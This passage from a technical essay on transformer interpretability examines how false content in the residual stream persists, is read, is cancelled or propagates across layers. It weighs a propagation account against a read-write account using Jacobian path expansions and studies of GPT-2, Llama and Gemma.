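Those small amounts can add up. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative. Suppose a neuron reads a direction in which the intended signal has size 1. One unrelated vector of the same size changes the reading by about 0.036. A hundred of them change it by about 0.36, because the total of contributions with mixed signs grows with the square root of their number. A single unrelated vector of length 20 changes it by about 0.72, almost three-quarters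 of the intended signal. The non-linear function damps low readings, but it can't remove interference of that size.

False content could therefore influence a component that isn't meant to use it, because the content is large or because much else is active at the same position. An engineer who found every component meant to use the content would still have missed part of its effect. This depends on superposition, a hypothesis about how trained models use the stream. The additive arithmetic doesn't require superposition, and Elhage and colleagues note that other researchers have since proposed competing theories.

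### Channels between known heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for channels in GPT-2 small between heads that earlier research had connected. Given a prompt such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Heads in layers 7 and 8, which Merullo et al. call inhibition heads, stop a "mover" head in layer 9 from copying the repeated name.

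When whole heads were scored against each other, pairs with a known connection did not reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One part of an inhibition head in layer 8 stood out, matching the mover head at five standard deviations above the average. The other inhibition heads showed the same pattern. A connection between two heads can thus occupy a single direction out of 768, and a score for the whole head can miss it.

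Removing the best-matched part of an inhibition head generally cut the mover head's preference for "Mary" over the first "John" by 7–14%, though for one of the four heads it had little effect. Changing the strength of the vector along that direction switched which name the mover head avoided. The vector represented a name's position in the list, first or second, rather than the name itself. If it had the wrong value, the model could give the wrong name even though it represented both names correctly everywhere else.

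Merullo and colleagues also connect this to a failure in GPT-2, which gets worse at recalling an item from a list as the list gets longer. They found that the model tracks positions in the list within a three-dimensional subspace, which becomes crowded when there are many items. Intervening on the mechanism often raised accuracy by more than 20%. All the items in the prompt are correct, so the error comes from the subspace's limited capacity.

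They found channels of one or two dimensions for queries and values but not for keys. They started from pairs of heads already known to interact, so their results do not show how common such channels are.

### A map of all the connections

Wang scored every possible connection in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 70% and 89% of head pairs had scores more than two standard deviations from chance. In models with random weights, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from chance in either direction, so training produces the pattern.

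For key composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs of attention heads are more closely aligned than chance predicts, and 34% are less closely aligned. In the less aligned pairs, one head writes in directions that the other reads unusually weakly. In the Pythia models, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, close alignment appears within the first thousand steps, and below-chance alignment appears only later. Alignment is much rarer among neurons. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 neuron pairs have a cosine of at least 0.2, where chance predicts 14, but these are about 0.02% of all pairs.

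So trained heads don't read everything equally or connect at random. But nearly half of all head pairs score above chance, so a high score is weak evidence that a given pair has a special relationship. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same kind and kept 1,051 of the 28,512 connections between heads in GPT-2 small.

Grouping the heads by these connections put all five known induction heads into a group of 30. To test the group, Wang gave the model a random string of tokens twice and measured how much better it predicted the second copy. Freezing the outputs of the 30 heads at their average values removed 94.7% of that improvement, compared with a median of 1.9% for matched random groups. Wang chose this group because its function was known, and the other groups remain untested.

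He then combined all the heads' scores to choose two directions in the residual stream and deleted them before every layer. This removed 82–96% of the same copying ability in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%.

The effect is less specific to copying than it sounds, because the deletion also raised the models' loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. In the three Pythia models, loss rose by at least 8.1 nats, so the probability they typically gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of more than 3,000. Models damaged that badly would lose almost any ability. The GPT-2 models, where loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats, are better evidence. But in two of them, deleting the two directions in which activations varied most destroyed slightly more of the copying, while also raising loss on ordinary text more. Wang also left out a seventh model, because deleting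 random directions removed 60–98% of its copying.

### Building a channel on purpose

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested the account by installing a writer and a reader in a 12-layer model that he trained with the GPT-2 small design. The writer is an attention head in layer 8 that marks each occurrence of "did" by writing a vector in a randomly chosen direction. The reader is a neuron in layer 10 that reads that direction and promotes the word "good".

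At the marked positions, "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3 among the possible next tokens. At other positions, it fell from rank 1751 to rank 1816. The edit raised the model's loss on other text by 0.111 nats.

In a related test, Oskin separated the write from the read. The write alone promoted an unrelated target word by a factor of 1.1, and the reader alone had no effect. Together they promoted it by a factor of 3.5. This comes close to directly demonstrating the account's central claim, that a vector does little until some component reads its direction. However, Oskin built the reader for this test, so the experiment shows that the stream can work this way but is weaker evidence that it does in trained models.

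Oskin therefore also tried neurons that the model had learned for itself. One neuron in layer 10 promotes the word "around". He used the neuron's weights to find the direction it reads, then wrote a vector in that direction at layer 8. "Around" rose from rank 1116 to 32. When he disabled the neuron's output, the same write raised the word only from rank 981 to 869. Across 12 neurons, an average of 86% of the effect passed through the targeted neuron. He had picked neurons that clearly promote a single word, so the figure may be lower for others.

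### Permitted channels and actual traffic

A map made from weights shows which channels the network permits, but not what passes through them on a particular prompt. A head may be well matched to a later one yet write almost nothing in the directions they share, or the later head may attend to a different position. Wang himself says the map shows potential connectivity and not traffic. To find out whether the falsehood about the Amazon took a certain route, a researcher has to run the model on that prompt.

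*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks connections in GPT-2 small on actual prompts. Tracing back from the mover heads, it found inhibition heads in every case, at a median rank of 4. But measured traffic can also mislead. Two first-layer heads that detect repeated tokens ranked first or second almost every time, even on counterfactual prompts, because they write at every position. Their high rank is therefore not evidence that they contribute anything specific to the task.

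### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure". In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that this linearity gives researchers much less than they tend to assume.

Suppose a researcher adds a vector *v* to the stream after layer *q*. If the network were linear in a useful sense, the state at a later layer would be the old state plus *v*, or plus some simple function of *v*. But every later component now receives a different input and may write something different. The new state is

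$$h'^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + v + \sum_{k=q+1}^{l} \left( \Delta a^{(k)} + \Delta m^{(k)} \right)$$

where each Δ is the change in what a later component adds. The sum is still exact, but the researcher can't know its later terms without running the model. The non-linear functions in the MLPs, the normalisation before each read and the attention weights all affect them.

Oskin added vectors to the stream before layer 3 and measured the cosine between each vector and the change it produced in later layers. The cosine was 0.89 one layer later, 0.70 after three layers and 0.25 after nine. At 0.25, the part of the change perpendicular to the original vector is nearly four times as long as the part along it. So after nine layers, most of the change is the network's response to the vector. None of the maps he fitted predicted the direction of that response.

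The claim that information persists therefore needs qualification. The original vector is still a term in the sum nine layers later, but later components read the total, and most of the change in that total is not the original vector.

Hewitt also objects to the idea that components read only certain directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that read from a 768-dimensional residual stream. If the layer's input matrix has full rank, the layer reads every direction, like the unselective reader in the table above. The claim that an error matters only where a component reads it would then rule out no errors, because every MLP would read all of them.

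A vector added along a direction that a component's weights ignore can still affect what the component reads, though usually only slightly, because normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its overall size. For example, adding a perpendicular vector one tenth as long as the stream makes the stream about 0.5% longer, which shrinks everything else the component reads by about 0.5%.

The read-write account needs the additive structure of a transformer only to let late components read early writes directly. Hewitt correctly points out that a network without residual connections can also be written as a sum, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer's output and 0 on all the earlier ones. But this argument goes too far, because a weight of 0 on an early layer's output means that a late component cannot read it directly.

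The linearity claim is narrower than the phrase "linear residual stream" suggests. Within a single run, a researcher can split any component's input exactly into contributions from earlier components, but this split does not predict what will happen if one of those components is removed. When Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a predicted token, the token's logit fell by only 42–50% of their combined contribution, because the remaining components' outputs also changed.

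The claim about subspaces still holds for attention heads and single neurons, because the sizes of their matrices limit what they can read. For a whole MLP layer, the claim becomes one about how strongly the layer responds to each direction, which researchers have to measure. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in useful ways. He asks only that researchers judge such methods by their results. In their experiments, Merullo and colleagues and Oskin met that standard by intervening and measuring what changed.

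## When do the two accounts agree, and where do their predictions differ?

For very small changes to the residual stream, the propagation account and the read-write account are two ways of writing the same equation. Each component's response is nearly proportional to the change it receives, so a researcher can run the model once, compute how sensitive each layer is and calculate the effect of any small change. Hewitt objected in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that a researcher cannot know how later components will respond to a change without running the model again, but this is less of an obstacle when the change is very small.

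### Multiplying out the layers

Let δ⁽⁰⁾ be a small difference between two runs in the embeddings at all positions, and let *J* with subscript *l* be the Jacobian of what layer *l* adds. Each layer multiplies the difference it receives by *I* + *J*, so after *L* layers

$$\delta^{(L)} \approx (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)\,\delta^{(0)}$$

This form matches the propagation account. Each layer receives the difference from the layer before, changes it and passes it on. For three layers, multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

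$$(I+J_3)(I+J_2)(I+J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2 + J_3J_2J_1$$

This form matches the read-write account because each term except *I* is a chain of reads and writes. In the term *J*₃*J*₁, layer 1 reads the original difference and writes a response, then layer 3 reads that response and writes its own. Layer 2 does not contribute. The term *I* carries the original difference to the end unchanged, and only *J*₃*J*₂*J*₁ includes a read and write by every layer.

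Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) introduced this way of splitting a network into paths in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, a study of image classifiers. Each path either enters or skips each layer, so a network of *n* layers has 2ⁿ paths, or about 268 million for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Deleting layer 2 from the three-layer network removes the four paths that use it and leaves *I*, *J*₁, *J*₃ and *J*₃*J*₁. Older networks without residual connections have only the path *J*₃*J*₂*J*₁, so deleting any layer breaks them, and the picture of an error passed from each layer to the next fits them exactly.

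Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, derives the expansion for the Jacobian, where it is exact, and notes that the terms add up to the total but their sizes do not. Two large paths can cancel each other. For example, if layer 3 erases a direction by writing the negative of whatever it reads there, the eight terms cancel in pairs along that direction (*I* with *J*₃, *J*₁ with *J*₃*J*₁, and so on). In a network of 48 feedforward blocks with random weights, Everett found that paths through only three blocks had the largest combined size, though training could change this.

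For an MLP, the reads and writes are visible inside the Jacobian. Leaving out normalisation,

$$J_l = W_{\text{out}}^{(l)}\, D_l\, W_{\text{in}}^{(l)}$$

where *D* holds the slope of each neuron's activation function on this particular prompt. If the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 form a path, the middle of their product contains layer 3's input weights multiplied by layer 1's output weights, which is a virtual weight matrix. The slopes extend virtual weights through neurons, but only for small changes on one prompt.

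Attention fits the same scheme. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) splits a head's response to a small change into two parts. One comes from the change in the vectors the head copies, as in value composition, and the other from the change in its attention weights, as in key and query composition.

The identity term depends on the architecture. Most current models normalise only the copy of the stream that each component reads, not the stream itself. The original 2017 transformer normalised the stream after every addition, and *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that the expansion for such models has no bare identity term. In those models, normalisation can change a difference even if no component reads it.

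*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) computes 1,000 of these matrices for each of 32 layers in Llama, OLMo and Gemma models. But each calculation uses a single token, so it leaves out any information that attention brings from other positions.

Jaca and colleagues also tested how well the approximation works. They made tiny changes of different sizes to one token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The resulting difference in the middle layers scaled as the 0.993 power of the initial change. Exact proportionality would give a power of 1.

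### Length and direction

The accounts can disagree as soon as a researcher reduces the difference vector to a single number, its length. Take a residual stream of only three numbers, and suppose that the final matrix compares the right answer with the wrong one by reading along (1, 0, 0). The first number alone then decides the answer. Three possible differences just before that final read would have these effects:

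| Difference | Length | Change in what the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| A = (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| B = (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| C = (1, 4.9, 0) | about 5 | 1 |

Difference C is a write of length 5 along roughly (0.2, 0.98, 0). The component that wrote it may serve an unrelated purpose, but the write overlaps slightly with the direction that decides the answer, and its length along that direction is 5 × 0.2 = 1. Superposition would produce this kind of cross-talk.

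A divergence measure, which is the distance between two runs, gives 5 for difference A and 1 for difference B. In a patching experiment, a researcher inserts each difference into the clean run and measures the change in the answer, which is 0 for A and 1 for B. The two methods therefore rank A and B in opposite orders. Difference C has a divergence of 5, like A, and changes the answer by 1, like B.

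Following whole vectors through the layers avoids this problem on either account. The two accounts disagree because of the extra assumption that larger disturbances do more harm, which a supporter of the propagation account can drop.

Following the length from layer to layer can mislead in the same way. For a small difference, Jaca and colleagues give its length after a layer as

$$\lVert (I+J)\,\delta \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^{\top} J\delta$$

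The last term is positive if the layer's response points along the difference and negative if it points against it. If a layer reads the first number and writes its negative, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for B, so the layer erases B, while A passes through at its full length of 5. If both were present, a divergence measure would still show a large error, even though the layer had removed B, the only part that could change the answer.

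The direction of an error matters in trained models too. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts an experiment by Gurnee that replaced an activation with either a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it or a random vector equally far from the original. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from a set of learned directions. Its reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than the random vector did. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated activations without changing their length and found that models were more sensitive to some directions than to others.

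Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise reports that some of Claude's reasoning depends on internal patterns that are smaller than its other representations.

Difference A is also a counterexample to the common inference that causal effects chain together. A false word can change the residual stream, and a change in the stream can change the answer, without that word changing the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that researchers should not expect such dependencies to chain together in neural networks unless the information has to pass through a bottleneck. With vectors, even a bottleneck is not enough. A can reach the answer only through the stream, but it has no effect because it changes the stream in a direction that the final matrix does not read. So if one experiment shows that layer 10 responds to a false premise and another shows that the answer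 depends on layer 10, researchers still have to test whether the premise influences the answer.

### Changes that cross a threshold

Suppose a neuron outputs 0 until its reading exceeds 2, and then outputs the excess. In the clean run its reading is 0, where the slope is 0, so the Jacobian predicts that no change in the reading will affect the neuron's output. That is correct for an increase of 1.5 but wrong for an increase of 3, which makes the neuron output 1.

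If two components each write 1.5 in the neuron's direction, neither has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 1. There is no unique way to divide that output between the two paths. More generally, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* that paths separate in a linear network, and in the gradients of any network, but not in the forward pass of a non-linear network, where each layer's function applies to the sum of what came before. They separate the paths by approximating each layer with polynomials, but the remainder does not necessarily vanish as they add higher-order terms.

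Elhage and colleagues get an exact split for changes of any size in attention-only models. They run the model once to collect the attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. Leaving normalisation aside, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. But holding the attention weights fixed excludes any error that works by changing where a head attends.

The two accounts suggest different results for an experiment that gradually increases false content. If every layer passes on a disturbance roughly in proportion, the damage should rise smoothly. If the content matters only through a neuron like this one, the damage should stay near zero until the neuron's total reading crosses the threshold, whichever components contributed to the total. Removing either of the two writes in the example would stop the error, although neither could have caused it alone.

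Some experiments have found sudden changes. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved step by step from one prompt's residual stream to another's and found that the output changed little until the residual stream reached a boundary, where the output changed sharply. Jaca and colleagues found that two nearly identical runs usually produced the same tokens for a while, then diverged quickly once they differed in a single token. The model always chose the highest-scoring token in these runs, so token selection itself acted as a threshold.

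These results are evidence against a smooth rise in damage, but they do not support the read-write account over every version of the propagation account. Akarlar's version, which includes attractors, also predicts sudden changes at a boundary.

### When the difference is not the false content

Of the eight terms in the expansion, only *I* is sure to carry the original difference unchanged. The other seven are responses to it. If we change the three-number example so that a middle layer reads the first number and writes twice that amount into the third, difference B enters this layer as (1, 0, 0) and leaves as (1, 0, 2).

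A researcher who treats the whole difference as the false content will conclude that the error has grown from length 1 to about 2.24. On the read-write account, the false content is unchanged, and a layer has added a consequence of it. This distinction affects how to correct the run, because subtracting (1, 0, 0) before the middle layer removes the whole difference, while subtracting it afterwards leaves (0, 0, 2), which later components can still read.

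If the final matrix also reads the third number in this version, A is harmful too, because its third number is 4. Whether a difference is harmless therefore depends on every later reader, so testing only one can't show that it is harmless.

### Errors that begin inside the network

The path expansion starts from a difference in the input, so if that difference is zero, all eight terms are zero and the equation predicts no difference in the output. But a component can produce an error from correct input, as the attention head that promotes "keep … in bay" does.

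A supporter of the propagation account can treat that head as the point where the error enters. The expansion then applies from that layer onward, with the head's mistake as the initial difference, and the two accounts again agree for small changes. But nothing before the head is wrong, so correcting an earlier layer would be useless, despite the principle that earlier is better. Under either account, the researcher also has to decide what the head should have written, because there is no matched clean run to take it from.

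### Predictions that experiments can test

The propagation account is easier to test in a strict version. In this version, an error has one source, follows one route through successive layers, keeps its content and does harm in proportion to its size. The read-write predictions below assume that a researcher has already specified the directions that matter and the components that read them.

| | Strict propagation account | Read-write account | Result against strict propagation | Result against read-write |
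|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Persistence** | The same false content is recognisable at every later layer, and a longer difference does more harm. | A written vector stays until a component writes its negative, and does harm only if something reads it. | A long difference reaches the last layer, and the answer stays right. | Late components respond only to what the last layer or two wrote. |
| **Localisation** | One layer and position holds the error first, and restoring that site restores the answer. | The error has a writer, a direction and one or more readers, possibly many layers apart. | The answer recovers only if a researcher restores several separate sites together. | Changing the named direction has no more effect than changing a random one by the same amount. |
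| **Redundancy** | Removing the source stops the error. | A second component may write the same direction, so the error can survive the loss of one writer. | The error survives the removal of its source. | The error survives when a researcher blocks the named direction at every reader. |
| **Intervention** | Earlier corrections work better than later ones. | Blocking every read works as well as removing the write, even in a late layer. | A small correction at one late reader works as well as an early one. | Corrections along the named direction fail, and only restoring the whole vector helps. |

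The architecture guarantees that an early write is still a term in the sum at a late layer, but an experiment on persistence can test whether late components use it. If they respond only to recent writes, direct reading across many layers is possible but unimportant, and the network behaves much like a chain.

### Extra assumptions and what they cost

Few researchers would defend the strict propagation account in full, but a supporter can repair it by relaxing three assumptions. If the error can take many routes, it can survive the removal of one source. If later components respond only to some directions, a large difference can be harmless. If the content can change form along the way, it may be unrecognisable at later layers. None of these observations then counts against the account.

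These repairs make the propagation account much more plausible, but it no longer makes predictions of its own. Like the read-write account, it now describes many routes, each a chain of selective reads and writes. Its only remaining distinctive claim is that influence runs forward through the layers, which is true of every transformer.

The read-write account has a similar weakness if researchers choose the directions after seeing the results. In the three-number example, a reader along (1, 0, 0) explains why B changed the answer and A did not. If A had changed the answer by 1 and B by 0, a reader along (0, 0, 0.25) would have explained that equally well. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, for any 768 linearly independent difference vectors and any list of measured effects, some direction gives readings that match every effect exactly. Such a match is not evidence that any component reads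 that direction. To get that evidence, researchers would have to predict the effect of a further difference vector before measuring it.

More flexible methods make it even easier to fit results after the fact. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines the related practice of translating a model's activations into the steps of an algorithm that researchers think the model follows. If the translation can be any function, it can match any model to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. With non-linear translations, swapping activations produced the result the algorithm predicted more than 80% of the time, even in models with random weights. The general result does not hold when only linear translations are allowed, but a single direction is already linear and can still fit 768 results after the fact.

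Researchers can instead take the directions from a component's weights, as Wang and Merullo and colleagues did, or from other prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the research behind Anthropic's report on Claude, describes a way to get them from other prompts. For each layer, the method computes the Jacobian from that layer to the last, averages it over 1,000 prompts, and multiplies the average by the matrix that produces the logits. This gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, an activation along a token's direction makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

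A researcher could therefore fix a direction for "Europe" before running the prompt about the Amazon, and predict that a correction along it will work better than an equally large correction elsewhere. The researcher would also have to fix in advance how many directions may combine at once. There are more directions than the stream has dimensions, and together they may span the whole stream, so without a limit they could describe almost any change to it. *Verbalizable Representations* sets such a limit but calls it "somewhat arbitrary".

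## Does erroneous content persist, grow or get cancelled across layers?

On the strict propagation account, false content present at layer 5 should still be recognisable at layer 20. On the read-write account, it stays until some component deletes it by writing its negative. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues saw only hints of such deletion, and researchers often assumed afterwards that each layer mostly adds to what earlier layers wrote. Recent measurements show that deletion is routine in several widely used models. However, these measurements were made on ordinary text, or on injected vectors and hardware faults, so they are only indirect evidence about false content.

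### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vector each layer adds to the residual stream at one token, attention and MLP output combined, with the vectors every other layer adds at the same token. The cosine between two of these vectors should be near zero if layers mostly add new content, and positive if they reinforce each other.

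Over about 100,000 tokens, the average cosine between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Cosines between layers further apart were mostly near zero or positive. The pattern appeared in five of the seven model families tested (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

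A cosine of −0.2 between the vectors that layers 10 and 11 add means that layer 11 partly cancels what layer 10 wrote. If the two vectors are equally long, layer 11 removes a fifth of what layer 10 wrote, measured along layer 10's direction. If layer 11's vector is twice as long, it removes two fifths.

Chance does not explain the result. Two random directions in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B have a cosine that typically differs from zero by only 0.016. Real layers write in a narrower range of directions, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared one layer's write at one token with the next layer's write at a different token. The average cosine was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.033. The second layer therefore opposes what the first wrote at that particular token, not just the first layer's usual direction.

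The models learn this opposition during pretraining. Published training snapshots of OLMo 7B show no consistent opposition at 5% of training. By 21%, it had appeared in the middle layers, and it then spread and strengthened.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer responds to the first by multiplying the first layer's write by factors between 0 and 2 before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the write. When they removed the write, the second layer often added something along the missing direction, which resembles the self-repair seen after ablations. At much larger factors, the opposition began to weaken. This may be why researchers often have to amplify a feature far beyond its normal range to change a model's output.

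MLPs do most of the cancelling. Their outputs oppose those of the preceding MLP and attention heads, whereas attention outputs tend to reinforce each other. Two findings count against normalisation as the cause. Under that explanation, each component reads a rescaled copy of the stream, so it has no information about the stream's length and might write too much, and the next layer then removes the excess. However, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 place their normalisation differently and still show the pattern. The next layer also removes some parts of a write far more than others, which a correction for excess length would not do.

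### What the next layer removes

Patrawala and colleagues used the Jacobian to find out which parts of a write disappear. For suitable directions *q* of length 1, the part of a small disturbance that remains along *q* after the next layer is

$$q^{\top}(I+J)\,q = 1 + \lambda$$

If λ is 0, the layer does not change the disturbance. If λ is −1, the layer removes the disturbance along *q*, and if λ is 0.5, the disturbance grows by half.

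They examined the 50 directions along which the earlier layer's write was largest, in 50 cases where the next layer opposed the previous one and 50 where it did not. The values of λ clustered near −1 and near 0.5 in the opposed cases, and near 0 in the others. So an opposing layer removes some directions almost entirely and strengthens others. The 50 directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the write's variance, so the rest of the write may behave differently.

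Patrawala and colleagues describe λ = −1 as a full reversal, but the equation covers only what remains along *q*. The layer may write something perpendicular to *q* in response to the same disturbance. They average the Jacobian with its transpose to obtain these directions, which discards the part of the layer's response that rotates a disturbance. For example, take a stream of two numbers and the Jacobian

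$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The analysis gives the direction (1, 0) a λ of −1. But this layer turns a disturbance of (1, 0) into (0, 1), which has the same length.

According to Jaca and colleagues, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* found that early layers mostly rotate disturbances and that only late layers respond almost symmetrically. Neighbouring layers oppose each other mainly in the first two-thirds of the network, which includes those early layers. Some content that seems cancelled may therefore have been rotated into a new direction, where a probe trained on the previous layer would miss it.

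In Patrawala and colleagues' "propose-and-reject" interpretation, one layer writes several candidate features, and the next, which has more context from attention, removes the unsuitable ones. For the token "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two.

This reading would explain why a layer would delete a write immediately, which otherwise seems wasteful because only one layer has had the chance to use it. It would also explain why cancellation is most frequent at tokens whose meaning depends on context, such as numbers, dates and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline had on average 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers with a cosine below −0.1, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". The number rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text.

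If propose-and-reject is right, models constantly produce and discard wrong candidates, and an error is a candidate that the next layer failed to discard. But Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test this hypothesis explicitly. They took their measurements on ordinary text without labelling any candidate as right or wrong, and a layer might also remove something true because the model no longer needs it. A test would have to show, for instance, that the next layer removes "thousand" more strongly than "million" in this number.

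### A write that later heads clear away

An earlier case of deletion, in the four-layer model gelu-4l, looks more like the removal of information that has already been used. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector that seems to carry information about position in the text. Across 300 prompts, the vector was still at about full strength after the second layer, but almost none of it remained after the third layer's attention heads had written their output. Six of those heads write in the direction opposite to the vector, and the median of their combined output along the vector's direction was −0.9 times the original.

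A patching experiment confirmed that the six heads respond to this write. When the researchers subtracted the first head's vector only from what the third-layer heads read through their value matrices, most of the removal stopped. The later heads therefore perform erasure in the strict sense, reading a vector and writing roughly its negative.

Multiplying a component's output by the final matrix can give a misleading estimate of its direct effect if later layers erase that output. By this measure, the first head appears to help gelu-4l predict "State" after "I went to university at Michigan". But its apparent contribution did not change when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so it can't be using the word "Michigan". Its output happens to overlap with the direction for "State", and later heads remove most of it before the model computes its answer. The same calculation could make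 a false write look harmful even if later layers erase it.

In gelu-4l, attention heads remove the vector two layers after it appears. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer cancels it, mostly through its MLP. A vector can therefore be available to several layers or only one, and neither account specifies which.

### Whether this refutes persistence

Elhage and colleagues claimed that information persists unless another layer actively deletes it. Many users of the read-write account also assumed that deletion is rare. Frequent deletion contradicts that added assumption but is consistent with the original claim.

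A researcher who finds false content at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B therefore cannot assume that a head at layer 15 can still read it. That assumption is safer in GPT-2, where neighbouring layers don't systematically oppose each other. But much of the evidence for reading across layers comes from models with GPT-2's design, including the channels that Merullo and colleagues found and the vector that Oskin wrote at layer 8 for a neuron at layer 10 to read. Such channels may be shorter or rarer in other model families.

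The strict propagation account does worse, because if one layer can remove part of what an earlier layer wrote and strengthen another part, the erroneous content may be unrecognisable within a few layers.

Some directions grow after the next layer, and writes from layers further apart do not usually oppose each other, so the measurements do not show that nearly everything lasts only one layer. If it did, the network would behave like a chain, and the read-write account would lose its main advantage.

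### Disturbances of equal size with unequal effects

Measuring an error by its size alone is not enough when its deletion depends on its direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* tests this dependence directly. The prediction is that a network computing with features in superposition should react more to disturbances along feature directions than along others, because it has to suppress cross-talk between features while letting real signals through.

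The main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, works like this:

1. Take the residual stream at the last token of a five-token prompt, at layer 2.
2. Rotate this vector by some angle toward a chosen direction, keeping its length the same.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the stream at the second-to-last layer has moved from its undisturbed state.
4. Increase the angle until this distance crosses a threshold.

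If *a* is the original vector, α the angle and *u* the chosen direction, made perpendicular to *a* and given length 1, the rotated vector is

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\lVert a \rVert\,u$$

For small angles, the stream at the later layer hardly changes. This region is called an activation plateau, and the angle at the threshold marks its edge.

The experiment then rotates toward mixtures of two directions. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the sizes of disturbance needed to reach the edge along each direction alone, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ the amounts of each in a mixture that just reaches it. The paper fits the exponent *p* in

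$$\left(\frac{u_1}{t_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{u_2}{t_2}\right)^p = 1$$

Once each direction is rescaled by its sensitivity, mixtures reach the edge at the same size as the pure directions if *p* is 2. If *p* is above 2, a mixture has to be larger, so the pure directions have a special status. When both directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) times as large as a pure disturbance to reach the edge. This factor is 1 for *p* = 2 and approaches 1.41 as *p* grows.

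The median *p* was 2.30 for concept directions, which the study built from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.02 for random directions. A stricter control also gave 2.02. It used average differences between unrelated prompts, which resemble real activations but share no concept. As the researchers rotated the concept directions toward random ones, *p* fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

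Concept directions also gave values above 2 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. The main comparison with random directions comes from Gemma-2-9B, so the evidence for a difference between the two is narrower than the evidence for concept directions alone.

The effect is modest. At *p* = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure disturbance. The true effect may be bigger, because the concept directions only approximate whatever features the model uses. In a toy network with known features, *p* was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the tested directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. But this network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so its values are a weak guide to a language model's.

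When the researchers measured the change in output probabilities, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. If only the amount of damage mattered, every direction would reach the edge of the plateau at the same angle. The difference in sensitivity is stronger evidence against an amount-only account than the exponent is, because even *p* = 2 allows some directions to be more sensitive than others. The exponent also suggests that the damping is tuned to directions with a meaning.

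A falsehood might therefore be damped less than noise. Replacing "Brazil" with "Europe" swaps one ordinary concept for another, so the difference probably lies partly along directions the network is sensitive to. The paper also considers a rival explanation, that the network pulls unusual states back toward those that normal text produces. That pull would also offer little protection against a false premise, because a false premise already produces a fairly normal state. Both inferences need a test with false prompts.

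### What happens to an injected disturbance

Three studies followed disturbances through the layers, and their results appear to conflict. The disturbance fades in one study and grows before shrinking in another. In the third, its effect depends on where it enters.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected vectors for concepts such as "Origami" into Llama 3.1 8B at the tokens of a single sentence. They subtracted an undisturbed run and found that the amount of the difference still pointing along the injected vector decayed roughly exponentially over later layers. The injected vector remains a term in the residual stream's sum, so its share can shrink only if later components write in the opposite direction.

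Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers opposed each other in the same model, which may explain the first step of this decay. This opposition doesn't obviously explain why the decay continues over many layers, since layers further apart did not usually oppose each other. Later layers may process an artificial vector differently from what an earlier layer normally writes.

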